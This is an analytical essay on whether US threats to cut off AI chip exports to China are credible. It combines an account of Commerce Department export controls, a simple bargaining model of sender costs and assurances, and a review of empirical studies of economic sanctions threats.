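# Sender costs and the credibility of threats to withhold AI chips

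## Who can withhold AI chips, and by what means

AI chips are specialised processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. American firms design most of the best ones. Since October 2022 the US government has required a licence to ship the most powerful of these chips to China. *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* (Becher, 2025) says the original purpose was to keep them from the Chinese military and surveillance agencies. Washington could also use the requirement to bargain with Beijing, by threatening to stop supply unless Beijing agreed to something, such as limits on how it develops AI, and promising to continue supply if it did.

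The effect of a threat to withhold AI chips depends on whether Beijing believes it. Stopping chip sales hurts the country that stops them, because its chipmakers lose customers and the other side may hold back goods of its own. Knowing this, the targeted government may decide that the threat is a bluff and concede nothing, even if the country making it could halt every legal shipment within a week. Beijing has some grounds for doubt, since Washington stopped sales of one Nvidia chip, the H20, in 2025 and reversed itself about three months later.

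In the literature on economic sanctions, the sender is the government that threatens or imposes a cutoff, and the target is the government it hopes to influence. The demand is what the sender wants. A threat is the announcement that a cutoff will follow unless the target meets the demand, and imposition is carrying out the cutoff. Suppose Washington told Beijing in January that it would stop licensing Nvidia chips in March unless Chinese data centres admitted inspectors. The United States would be the sender, China the target, and inspection the demand. The threat would come in January, and imposition would follow in March only if Beijing refused and Washington went ahead.

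A sender's ability to withhold AI chips is distinct from its resolve and from the credibility of its threat. Ability depends on factories, law and policing. Resolve is the sender's actual willingness to carry out the threat, which the target cannot see. Credibility is the target's estimate of the chance that the sender will carry it out. A sender may have both the ability and the resolve and still not be believed, in which case the cutoff goes ahead and both countries bear the losses.

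A remark from Beijing in November 2026 illustrates the third question. Days after a new US chip rule took effect, Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said that China was "having some patience for the US as it tries to decide" what it wants. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) also quotes him as saying that different US agencies have "different practices". A ministry researcher talking to the foreign press is taking part in the bargaining, so the remark is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately think. Still, Zhou treated Washington's intentions as unsettled even though it had just acted.

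### Where the chips come from

Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD design AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the fast memory that sits beside the processor. A few toolmakers, including ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials in California, supply the machines used in the factories. Because there are so few firms at each step, a government that can give orders to a handful of them can stop the supply of finished chips.

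The United States can give orders to some of these firms directly because they are American. It controls exports by the others through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses at least one of these. A chip shipped from Taiwan to a third country can therefore need an American licence even if it never enters the United States. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest regulations, the version of the rule for advanced computing chips covers destinations worldwide.

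Part of this hold depends on allies. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the US strategy depends on either allies' ability to impose their own controls or American rules that extend into allied countries. The second route is less friendly. *Back to the Future*, a note by the research firm Rhodium Group on the H20 reversal of July 2025, lists among Washington's draft measures one that would use the foreign direct product rule to force Japan and the Netherlands to follow US policy on servicing chipmaking machines in China.

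China also has a domestic supplier, Huawei. Rhodium Group reported that internal US government estimates in mid-2025 put that year's output of Huawei's Ascend AI chips at 200,000. Other estimates ran to 700,000 or more because they included parts that Huawei had obtained from TSMC through two little-known Chinese design firms. By then, Nvidia had shipped more than 3.6 million Blackwell chips that year. These figures don't account for how powerful each chip is, and Huawei has had well over a year since then to expand.

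Some American chips reach Chinese users whatever the law requires. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Chinese users get more computing power by renting it from overseas data centres than from smuggled chips. The Straits Times cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that by the end of 2027 overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power and smuggled chips another 7%. The forecast does not account for the November 2026 US rule aimed at these rentals. The United States can therefore cut China's supply deeply but not completely, and a Chinese government weighing a threat will count only the part it expects to lose.

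### How the Commerce Department opens and closes supply

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is the office in charge. Its basic tool is the licence requirement, a rule that an export needs government permission. BIS can grant a licence application, refuse it or leave it pending. Leaving it pending for a year stops the sale as surely as refusing it, and no one has to announce a decision.

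BIS usually creates a licence requirement by publishing a rule. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counts three such rules in October 2022 and October 2023, which set up the controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. BIS can act quickly by issuing an "interim final rule", which binds companies before BIS takes their comments. It filed the one on rented computing power on 16 November 2026, put it into force on 19 November, and will take comments until 19 January 2027.

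A government can also leave a published rule unenforced. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. Four months later, under President Trump, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS formally withdrew most of the rule only in November 2026, and until then companies could not be sure which parts were still in force.

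BIS can restrict a single company's exports without publishing a rule by sending it an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that certain exports now need a licence. Nvidia got one on 9 April 2025. It covered the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet earlier US rules for China, and any chip of equivalent performance. The government had very little to repeal when it changed course in July because, as Rhodium Group points out, BIS had still not issued a final rule to back up the letter.

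Officials can relax controls as quickly, because they can approve more exports without changing the license requirement. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a stronger chip than the H20 from the same "Hopper" generation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, then pressed staff to speed up the approvals, three people told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

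The US Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, about a quarter of the 3.4 million covered by licence applications, according to a congressional release reported in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals came over six months, according to the title of Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). An approval only permits a sale, and it is unclear how many of the chips arrived.

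The executive branch can take all these steps without a vote, but its offices do not always take the same position. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A foreign government trying to predict the next decision therefore also has to predict which office will make it.

Congress can also restrict chip sales by statute, which is harder to undo than a letter. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills to tighten chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico. The main bill is the AI Overwatch Act. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), it would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips, one generation ahead of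 the H200, for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

Between October 2022 and December 2026 Washington tightened and loosened its controls several times, and Beijing answered with measures of its own.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools bound for China | Becher |
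| 17 October 2023 | BIS extends the requirement to more chips and more tools | Becher |
| December 2024 | China bans exports of certain critical minerals to the United States after wider US chip curbs | The Straits Times |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which it declines to enforce from May | Morrison Foerster |
| 9 April 2025 | A BIS letter to Nvidia restricts sales of the H20 | Rhodium Group |
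| 14 July 2025 | Nvidia announces that the White House has promised it H20 licences | Rhodium Group |
| September 2025 | China's internet regulator bars Chinese technology firms from buying Nvidia's AI chips | Becher |
| November 2025 | China suspends its minerals ban after a trade truce with the United States | The Straits Times |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China | CRS |
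| 19 November 2026 | A BIS rule on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies takes effect | Morrison Foerster |
| 3 December 2026 | The Senate Banking chair backs adding chip bills to the annual defence bill | Political Wire |

### Denial and coercion

A government may cut off chips to deny them to the target, because it fears what the target would do with the computing power. Denial needs no demand. A government may also use a cutoff to coerce the target into giving it something else. The two motives can be distinguished by whether the sender would start selling again if the target gave in, as it would if it had wanted a concession, or keep the cutoff in place, as it would if it wanted denial.

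A threat to withhold chips is more credible when the sender gains from the target's lack of them, because the sender then benefits from a cutoff even if the target never yields. But such a sender also has less reason to resume deliveries once the target has complied. If the sender would much rather sell, Beijing could trust its promise to supply chips more readily than its threat to withhold them.

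Rhodium Group makes a similar distinction between "foundational" controls, meant to contain China's chip and AI development, and "transactional" ones, meant for bargaining. It counts the limits on chipmaking machines as foundational. It cites the curbs on chip-design software, which Washington imposed and then withdrew during the 2025 trade talks, as an example of transactional controls. The H20 restriction is harder to classify because officials first described it as a bargaining chip when they were already lifting it.

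Washington once separated denial from bargaining more clearly. CRS's *U.S. Export Controls and China* refers to a past US practice of rejecting Chinese efforts to negotiate over the controls. When a government refuses to trade its controls for anything, there is little doubt that it means them for denial. Once it has traded one away, the target has to consider whether each new restriction is also negotiable.

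The rule of November 2026 raised that doubt. BIS attached no demand to it and said its purpose was to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions, which is denial. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, called it "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*, 2026). Guo used "coercion" loosely, to mean any kind of pressure. But the timing invited suspicion, because the rule came out days before Trump was to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, and the trade truce was due to expire on 10 January (Ganglani, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, 2026).

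Bargaining over an AI agreement would be coercion in this sense, combined with a promise. The US and Chinese governments launched talks on AI at a summit in Washington in September 2026, according to Open Magazine's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, the presidents agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). An exchange of chips for limits on AI is still hypothetical, but China could, for example, admit inspectors to its largest data centres to count the chips and check what they are running, or cap the computing power that any company uses to train a single model.

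Concessions like these take years to deliver, and China could stop at any time. Beijing would have to keep believing that a breach would end its supply of chips and that compliance would maintain it. Promising continued supply is more awkward for Washington than threatening to end it, because the reward for limiting AI training would be more of the hardware that training needs.

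## A model of when a threat is believed

A simple game shows how much a cutoff can cost the sender before the target stops believing the threat, and how little it can cost before the target stops believing the promise to keep supplying. The game uses the basic moves that Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, found in most theories of sanctions, and its treatment of signals follows Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. Neither published the game in this form. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates for the United States or China.

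### The moves

In the earlier example, Washington threatens to stop licensing Nvidia chips unless Chinese data centres admit inspectors. Beijing can concede or refuse. If it refuses, Washington must either impose the cutoff or back down.

Most versions of the game end there. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) adds a choice for the sender after the target has conceded. Washington may still decide to stop the chips once its inspectors are in place, and Beijing will consider that before it lets the inspectors in.

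If both governments knew exactly what each outcome was worth to the other, and could divide the demand as finely as they liked, Washington would never have to carry out a cutoff. Drezner explains that a cutoff destroys trade both sides value, so they do better to settle beforehand. Either the target gives in to the threat, or the sender sees that a threat would fail and doesn't make one. Governments still impose sanctions, partly because each knows its own resolve better than its rival does and has a motive to exaggerate it.

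### When the sender would carry out the threat

Let C be the sender cost, meaning everything the United States would lose by carrying out the cutoff, including Nvidia's sales and the harm from any Chinese retaliation. D is the denial value, which is what Washington gains from China's lack of chips even if China never admits an inspector. V is the value of inspections to Washington, and p is the probability that the cutoff, once in force, later leads China to accept them. A is the audience cost, the political punishment a leader suffers for making a threat and not carrying it out. C, D, V and A are in the same arbitrary units.

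Imposing the cutoff is worth D + pV − C to Washington, and backing down is worth −A. Washington therefore carries out its threat only if

C ≤ D + pV + A

If D = 3, p = 0.2, V = 10 and A = 1, the right-hand side is 3 + 2 + 1, or 6. Washington would impose a cutoff that cost it 5 but not one that cost it 7. The inspections are worth 10 to Washington but add only 2 to the cost it will accept, because a cutoff has only a one-in-five chance of securing them.

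### When the target would concede

Beijing has to decide whether to concede without knowing all these numbers. Let L be what China loses if Washington cuts off its supply of AI chips, K what China loses by conceding, and q Beijing's estimate of the probability that Washington will carry out its threat.

If Beijing trusts the promise of supply, conceding costs it K and nothing more. Defying costs nothing if Washington is bluffing. If Washington is not bluffing, China loses L, and with probability p it ends up conceding anyway and pays K as well. The expected cost of defiance is q(L + pK), so Beijing concedes if

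q ≥ K / (L + pK)

With L = 12 and K = 5, q must reach 5/13, or about 0.38. Beijing should give way even if it thinks Washington is probably bluffing, because a cutoff would hurt it much more than the inspectors would.

q might come from Beijing's uncertainty about C. Suppose Beijing knows every other number and thinks any value of C from 3 to 9 is equally likely. Washington would act at any cost up to 6, which covers half the range, so q is 0.5 and Beijing concedes. Now suppose the chip trade stays the same, but Beijing decides that nobody in America would punish the president for backing down. A falls to 0, and Washington would act only at a cost up to 5. q drops to one third, and Beijing defies the threat.

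A threat can fail even when the target is certain it will be carried out. With these numbers, L has to be at least 4 for the threat to work. Below that, China would rather accept the cutoff and a one-in-five chance of conceding later than concede at once. Every chip China can buy from Huawei or rent abroad lowers L.

### When the sender would keep its promise

Once the inspectors are at work, Washington has what it asked for. It can keep supplying, or it can stop the chips anyway, in which case it gains D and loses C. It also pays B, the price of breaking its promise of supply. B might include distrust among allies, or the loss of the inspections if China throws the inspectors out. Washington keeps its promise only if

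C + B ≥ D

Scholars have often taken this condition for granted. According to Pauly, they reasoned that punishment also costs the punisher, so no sensible government would punish a target that had complied. This reasoning holds when D is zero, but it can fail when the sender also wants denial.

Together the two conditions on the sender give a window:

D − B ≤ C ≤ D + pV + A

With B = 0, the window runs from 3 to 6. If C is above 6, Washington would back down. If C is below 3, Washington would stop the chips whether or not Beijing conceded, so Beijing has no reason to concede.

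The rule for q assumed that Beijing trusted Washington's promise. Suppose instead that Beijing sees one chance in four that Washington will stop the chips after the inspectors arrive. Its expected loss from conceding is then 5 plus a quarter of 12, or 8, and q has to reach 8/13, about 0.62, for it to concede. If Beijing thinks a cutoff is equally likely whether or not it complies, it never concedes, however much the cutoff would hurt.

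The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s that "one more step and I shoot" works only if it carries an implied assurance that the gunman won't shoot if the other person stops. Governments have paid little attention to this. By Pauly's count, US National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contain on average thirteen times as many threats as such assurances. Pauly's account of Libya suggests that targets care about them. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when the American threat was most believable, Muammar Qaddafi asked for assurances and gave up his nuclear programme once he had them. American and British aircraft helped to overthrow him eight years later.

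The closest published parallel to the window concerns military power. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue that power makes a state's threats more credible and its assurances less so, because a state that can act with little loss to itself can also make further demands. They asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in 2025 in which China demanded recognition of its claim to islands that Japan administers. Respondents who read that China was the stronger power in the region found its threats more believable and its assurances less believable. Respondents also trusted the assurances more if they had read that China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam. Members of the public reading a story are a poor stand-in for a government, but they drew both inferences without training in the theory. In the game, this kind of power lowers C, moving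 it away from the upper limit and towards the lower one.

### Moving one number at a time

Each row below changes one of the starting numbers and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Values of C at which both the threat and the promise hold | Belief (q) at which the target concedes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 to 6 | 0.38 |
| A rises from 1 to 3 | 3 to 8 | 0.38 |
| B rises from 0 to 2 | 1 to 6 | 0.38 |
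| V rises from 10 to 20 | 3 to 8 | 0.38 |
| p rises from 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 to 9 | 0.34 |
| D rises from 3 to 6 | 6 to 9 | 0.38 |
| L falls from 12 to 6 | 3 to 6 | 0.71 |
| K rises from 5 to 10 | 3 to 6 | 0.71 |

Unlike the other terms, denial value (D) moves the window without widening it. Suppose a cutoff costs Washington 5. At D = 3, this cost is inside the window. At D = 6, it is below the window, and Beijing would expect to lose the chips even if it complied. At D = 0, the window runs from 0 to 3, so the cost is above it and the threat is a bluff.

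In practice some of these numbers change together. A cap on the computing power any Chinese company may use to train a model would probably be worth more to Washington than inspections, and it would also cost China more. Asking for more therefore makes the sender more willing to act but the target less willing to yield. If both V and K double, for example, Washington will bear a sender cost of up to 8, but Beijing gives way only when q reaches 0.71.

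### Costs that weaken a threat and costs that strengthen it

In this game, a higher sender cost makes a threat harder to believe. Yet some scholars argue that costly sanctions are more believable than cheap ones. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) reviews their arguments. David Baldwin argued that a government may gain credibility by choosing an expensive way to send its message. Lisa Martin argued that a great power can more easily persuade other countries to join its sanctions when it visibly bears a cost itself.

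Distinguishing two kinds of cost resolves most of the disagreement. Washington incurs C only if it carries out the cutoff, so a high C is a reason to back down. But Washington can't recover the money it spends to signal its threat by backing down, and a government that was only bluffing might not have spent it.

Writers on military threats have had a similar argument. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's book *Cheap Threats* (2016) argues that drones, contractors and a volunteer army have made force so cheap for the United States that its threats no longer show resolve. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, replies that if force were so cheap, no adversary would doubt America's willingness to use it. Sechser thinks adversaries doubted its willingness to fight long ground wars, which remained expensive. Chamberlain finds that American threats succeeded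 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% afterwards, but these figures do not settle the matter because they cover only 19 cases, and Sechser lowers the Cold War rate to 27% by reclassifying three of them. The distinction between short and long efforts also applies to chips. Washington could hold up licences for a month at little cost, so Beijing would learn almost nothing from it about whether Washington could endure a three-year ban.

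Fearon distinguishes two ways a government can use costs to show resolve. It can sink costs, which means incurring them now regardless of what happens later, or tie its hands, which means arranging to incur costs later only if it backs down.

Washington would be sinking costs if it halted all chip sales to China for the month before its deadline, since the lost revenue would not come back whatever Beijing did. Suppose the halt costs 4, a full cutoff costs 5, and Beijing cannot tell whether Washington values inspections at 10 or only at 2. A government that values them at 10 would carry out its threat, because the cutoff costs less than its limit of 6. The cutoff costs more than the limit of 4.4 for a government that values them at 2, so that government would be bluffing. If Beijing concedes after the halt, the government that values inspections at 10 still comes out 6 ahead. The bluffing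 government would lose 2 even if Beijing conceded, so it would not order the halt. Beijing can therefore conclude from a halt that the threat is real.

This works only because the two governments differ in how much they want the inspections. If both wanted the inspections equally and differed only in C, the bluffer would gain as much from a concession as the other government and would be as willing to pay for the halt. An expensive gesture is therefore better evidence that Washington cares about its demand than that it can bear a cutoff.

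Tying hands directly changes the sender's choice. A president could announce the demand and the deadline in a televised address. This does Washington no harm if Beijing concedes, but it raises A, because voters and opponents would remember a deadline that passed without action. Suppose C is 7. Washington would back down if A were 1, but raising A to 3 raises its limit to 8, so it would go ahead. The risk is that Beijing defies the threat anyway. Washington would then impose a cutoff that leaves it 2 worse off, when without the address it could have backed down and lost only 1.

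Fearon's model has the same trade-off. Its leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war. They never bluff with either kind of signal. Real governments sometimes do, which Fearon acknowledged as a puzzle. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) offers a possible explanation. Mobilising an army sinks costs and also ties hands, because it improves the chance of winning. Bluffing becomes possible in a model where one act does both. Many moves over chips would also do both. If Washington spent political capital on bringing Japan and the Netherlands into a cutoff, it would sink costs in advance and also raise p.

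A government can also pay part of the cost of its threat early. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, calls these reducible costs, because the government gets some of the value back if it follows through. One example would be stockpiling the minerals that China might withhold, which is expensive but lowers C. Quek tested several kinds of signal on 1,707 American adults, who read about one country threatening another over territory. Signals that sank costs or tied hands made the threat more believable only when the cost was high, while reducible costs helped even when it was low. For chips, however, a reserve can be too large. A reserve that lowered C from 7 to 5 would move Washington into the window, but if a bigger one lowered it to 2, Beijing would believe Washington's threat and doubt its promise. Pauly calls this kind of trade-off the assurance dilemma.

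### Why rivals concede less

A threat that the target believes may still gain the sender very little. Drezner's 1999 book opens with two cases. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, United Nations sanctions cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product, but it still would not give up any Kuwaiti territory. A year later, the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to stop it from building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused the terms and lost the next election, and his successor, Yitzhak Rabin, accepted them.

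Drezner attributes the difference partly to the gap in opportunity costs, which is how much more the target loses than the sender while trade between them is stopped, and partly to how much the two governments expect to quarrel in future. A target that expects more quarrels holds out because it worries that a concession will strengthen its rival and make the target look weak. The same expectation makes the sender more willing to accept losses of its own, because a setback for the target gives the sender an advantage in the next dispute. Rivals therefore threaten each other often but get little from it, and less than allies tend to get from their rare threats.

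| | Few future conflicts expected | Many future conflicts expected |
|---|---|---|
| Target loses much more than sender | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Target loses only slightly more | No attempt at coercion | Minor concessions |

An expectation of conflict raises D for the sender and K for the target. If D is 6 and K is 10, Washington would bear a sender cost of up to 9, so its threat is more believable than before, but Beijing will not concede until q reaches 0.71. The window also starts at a sender cost of 6, so Beijing cannot trust Washington's promise unless a cutoff would cost Washington at least that much.

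Iraq and Israel differ in more than their relations with the United States. The United Nations wanted Iraq to hand back a conquered country, while Washington wanted Israel to stop building houses, and a government might well accept the smaller demand whether it came from a friend or an enemy. The argument is still plausible for chips. Washington and Beijing clearly expect more disputes, which on Drezner's account limits a chip threat to moderate concessions, or to minor ones if the cutoff would cost the United States nearly as much as China. Washington might get more from an AI agreement if it asked for limits that Beijing partly wanted for its own reasons, since K would then be low.

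### What the model leaves out

The game treats each government as a single player facing one other. But a chip threat has several audiences, including Congress, the chipmakers and the allies whose factories supply the parts, and some of them can act independently. Pauly notes that targets often face more than one coercer and fear that satisfying one will not stop another. Whatever the value of C for the White House, China could admit the inspectors, keep its bargain with the president and still lose the chips because Congress had blocked the licences.

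The model also assumes that the game is played only once, but governments that expect to meet again care about what a concession leads to. Inspectors who counted the chips in a Chinese data centre would learn things that could help Washington frame its next demand, and Pauly lists this fear of revealing information among the reasons targets refuse. But Cebul and colleagues argue that a powerful state can make its assurances believable by building a reputation for restraint, which means keeping the bargains it has forced on others and not asking for more. When a sender backs down, as Washington did over the H20, it changes q for its next threat. L also falls each year that Huawei expands its output, so a threat that would once have worked may no longer do so.

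The game also assumes that only Beijing is uncertain. In practice, Washington may not know its own C until China has retaliated, and it would have to guess at China's losses as well. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi 2021) describes an earlier model by Morgan and Anne Miers in which the sender does not know whether the target is weak or tough. A weak target would give in once sanctions began, but it sometimes defies the threat, hoping that the sender will mistake it for a tough one and back down. It does this more often when sanctions would cost the sender more. High sender costs therefore make threats fail more often but make imposed sanctions succeed more often, because more of the targets that are sanctioned are weak. Morgan and Kobayashi looked for this pattern in past cases and did not find it. They suspect that senders and targets pay much less attention to each other than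 bargaining models assume.

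## What studies of past sanctions threats found

Bargaining models are hard to test against history because the most successful threats leave little evidence. When a target gives in at once, the sender has no reason to impose sanctions, so a researcher who collects cases of imposed sanctions misses the threat. Political scientists call the resulting bias a selection effect.

Suppose governments threaten sanctions against 100 targets and 50 concede. The governments impose sanctions on 30 of the 50 that refuse and take no action against the other 20. Of the 30, 6 concede later. A study of only imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 20%, although the threats led to concessions in 56 of the 100 cases. The 20% also doesn't show how sanctions would affect an average target, because the targets most afraid of sanctions conceded before any were imposed.

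The early literature had this problem. Drezner points out that the standard collection of cases, by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, put the success rate of sanctions between 1900 and 1990 at 34%, but that only 5 of its 116 cases ended at the threat stage. Robert Pape judged the same cases more strictly and lowered the rate to 5%. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi write in *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (2014) that older case studies were worse still, because they tended to pick sanctions famous for dragging on without success. Cebul and colleagues cite a review of 15 prominent cases of American coercive diplomacy that found no complete successes, but the same doubt applies to it.

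Other threats are missing from the record because the sender expected them to fail and never made them. Peksen and Peterson (2016), in *Sanctions and Alternate Markets*, found signs of this between 1950 and 2005, when the United States used sanctions less often against countries whose allies had large economies and could replace the lost trade. A government that expects a cutoff to ruin its own industry probably also avoids threatening one, so the record is likely to contain few of the threats that would cost the sender most.

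### Concessions before and after sanctions begin

To avoid the selection effect, Drezner needed threats that were on record even when no sanctions followed. He used American threats made to open foreign markets under Section 301 of US trade law, to enforce labour standards in developing countries, and to make other countries protect the environment. In each area, officials followed a formal procedure for threatening sanctions, and other scholars had already recorded the results. Those scholars counted a concession as significant only if the target acted on its promise.

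Across the 195 cases, targets made significant concessions in 67% of those that ended at the threat stage and 42% of those in which the United States imposed sanctions. The respective rates were 56% and 33% in trade disputes, 58% and zero in labour disputes (where the United States imposed sanctions in only seven cases), and 92% and 53% in environmental disputes. In some of the environmental cases, the target conceded within days of the sanctions taking effect, once it realised that the United States was not bluffing.

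Pape and others object that we can learn little about security disputes from quarrels over fishing nets. Drezner replies that higher stakes should make sanctions fail more often at both stages, so most successes would still come at the same stage. His reply is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how often security threats succeed.

The comparison also makes threats look more effective than they were. Drezner's 67% excludes every threat that a target defied until Washington imposed sanctions. Of all 195 threats, 46% won a significant concession before sanctions began. Morgan and Kobayashi also counted all threats, using 625 made by many countries over many kinds of issue. The table counts both sets of cases the same way.

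| | Drezner | Morgan and Kobayashi |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 195 | 625 |
| Target conceded before sanctions | 90 | 134 |
| Neither concession nor sanctions | 45 | 206 |
| Sender imposed sanctions | 60 | 285 |
| Target conceded after sanctions | 25 | 93 |
| Success rate if the case ended at the threat stage | 67% | 39% |
| Success rate once the sender imposed sanctions | 42% | 33% |
| Share of all threats that won a concession before sanctions | 46% | 21% |

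In both sets most of the concessions came before sanctions began, 78% of them in Drezner's cases and 59% in Morgan and Kobayashi's. So the selection effect is real. But the wider sample gives little reason to think that threats usually work, since about four in five failed to win even a partial concession on their own. (Morgan and Kobayashi count negotiated settlements as failures, so some of their 206 cases ended in a compromise.)

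When targets refused to comply, senders imposed sanctions 57% of the time in the first set and 58% in the second. A government with no other evidence might use that rate as its starting estimate of q, the chance that a sender will do what it threatens. In the chip game, a q of 0.58 is high enough to make Beijing admit inspectors if doing so lowers its payoff by 5, but not if it lowers its payoff by 10.

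### The dataset behind most of the evidence

Morgan and Kobayashi, like most later researchers, took their cases from the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset, which covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 of these cases and only threatened them in 567. The United States was the main sender in 48% of cases, and China was the target in 3.2%, or about 45. Nearly half the cases are purely trade disputes.

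Researchers on the project searched news archives for possible cases, wrote a summary of each, and gave the summaries to coders. A threat could be an official's statement, a draft bill, or a law that would trigger sanctions if the target took a certain action, and it did not have to be specific. If a sender made a threat and nobody mentioned it again for a year, the coders closed the case. They rated the expected cost to each side as minor, major or severe, mainly from press reports at the time. For the outcome, they recorded whether the target gave in fully or partly, the two sides settled, the sender gave up, or the dispute ended in stalemate, and whether this happened before or after sanctions began.

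These rules are poorly suited to chip controls. TIES includes a restriction only if the sender wants the target to change its policy, so a control meant purely for denial should be left out. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power came with no demand and would probably not qualify, although the distinction is not entirely clear, since "deny strategic materials" is one of the issues a coder can choose. Newspapers might never report a licence application that officials leave pending for a year, or a warning that an American official gave a Chinese one in private. About a quarter of the cases in TIES have no recorded threat, and Morgan and Kobayashi suspect that in many of these the threat was made privately.

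### What the target stands to lose

The best-supported finding is that threats work better when sanctions would hurt the target more. Whang, McLean and Kuberski (2013), in *Coercion, Information, and the Success of Sanction Threats*, tested whether targets yield because they depend on trade with the sender or because they learn something new about the sender's resolve from the threat. They found robust support for the first explanation and none for the second. They measured dependence by total trade between the two countries, which is crude because most sanctions stop only part of that trade. Chips are a small share of what China buys from abroad, but losing them could matter far out of proportion to that share.

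In *Success of economic sanctions threats*, Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021) instead used the TIES cost ratings, which refer to the particular sanction threatened. They looked at 280 cases that ended without sanctions and counted a negotiated settlement as a success. Each step up the scale, from minor to major or from major to severe, multiplied the odds of success by 5.9. A threat with a one-in-four chance of success at minor cost would have about a two-in-three chance at major cost. The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error is compatible with a multiple from about 3 to 12.

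Those 280 cases are also a biased sample, because they exclude threats that the target defied and the sender then carried out. Morgan and Kobayashi found that senders followed through more often when sanctions would hurt the target badly, about 66% of the time against 55%. The sample therefore omits more of the failures among costly threats, which makes those threats look more successful than they were. This can't be the whole explanation, because when Walentek and colleagues also analyzed 556 threats, including those that led to sanctions, each step in cost still multiplied the odds of success by between 3 and 4. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a paper on foreign aid, cites another analysis of TIES that found threats of severe harm far more effective than the rest.

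For chips, this is evidence about L, China's loss from a cutoff, and it supports the idea that a threat weakens as Huawei's output grows. But Walentek and colleagues also used a cost measure that accounts for each country's market power, and found that threats succeeded less often against targets with complex economies and more market power than the sender. China has a complex economy and considerable market power in critical minerals.

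### What the sender stands to lose

Few of these studies look closely at sender cost. Morgan and Kobayashi provide the most direct evidence, from 625 threats. About 23% of threats succeeded when sanctions would have cost the sender little and the issue was not among the security matters that Morgan and Kobayashi counted as most important to senders. About 8% succeeded when the expected cost to the sender was major or severe. One would expect this difference from the condition C ≤ D + pV + A.

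The result is fragile. When Morgan and Kobayashi added controls for trade, alliances, democracy and the clarity of the demand, missing data cut the sample to 434 cases and the effect was no longer statistically significant, meaning chance could plausibly explain it. The estimated effect hardly changed, however, so the loss of significance seems to reflect a lack of data rather than show that sender cost doesn't matter.

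Walentek and colleagues had sender-cost ratings for 875 cases, and the average was 1.06 on the scale from 1 (minor) to 3, so at most about 50 cases can have been rated above minor. Either costly threats are rare, as the selection effect would suggest, or the scale rates them as minor. The coders judged cost by its effect on the sender's whole economy, so a cutoff that took billions of dollars from one chipmaker might count as minor, even if that chipmaker had influence with the president.

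Morgan and Kobayashi also found that threats over military action, territory or arms supplies succeeded only about 11% of the time. Senders ought to be resolute on these issues, but the threats probably fail because targets care about them too. Limits on AI training would probably be closer to this group than to a tariff dispute. Threats did much better when the sender stated exactly what the target had to change. By their estimate, a clear demand would raise a 10% chance of success to about 32%, although governments may also state their demands most clearly when they expect the target to comply.

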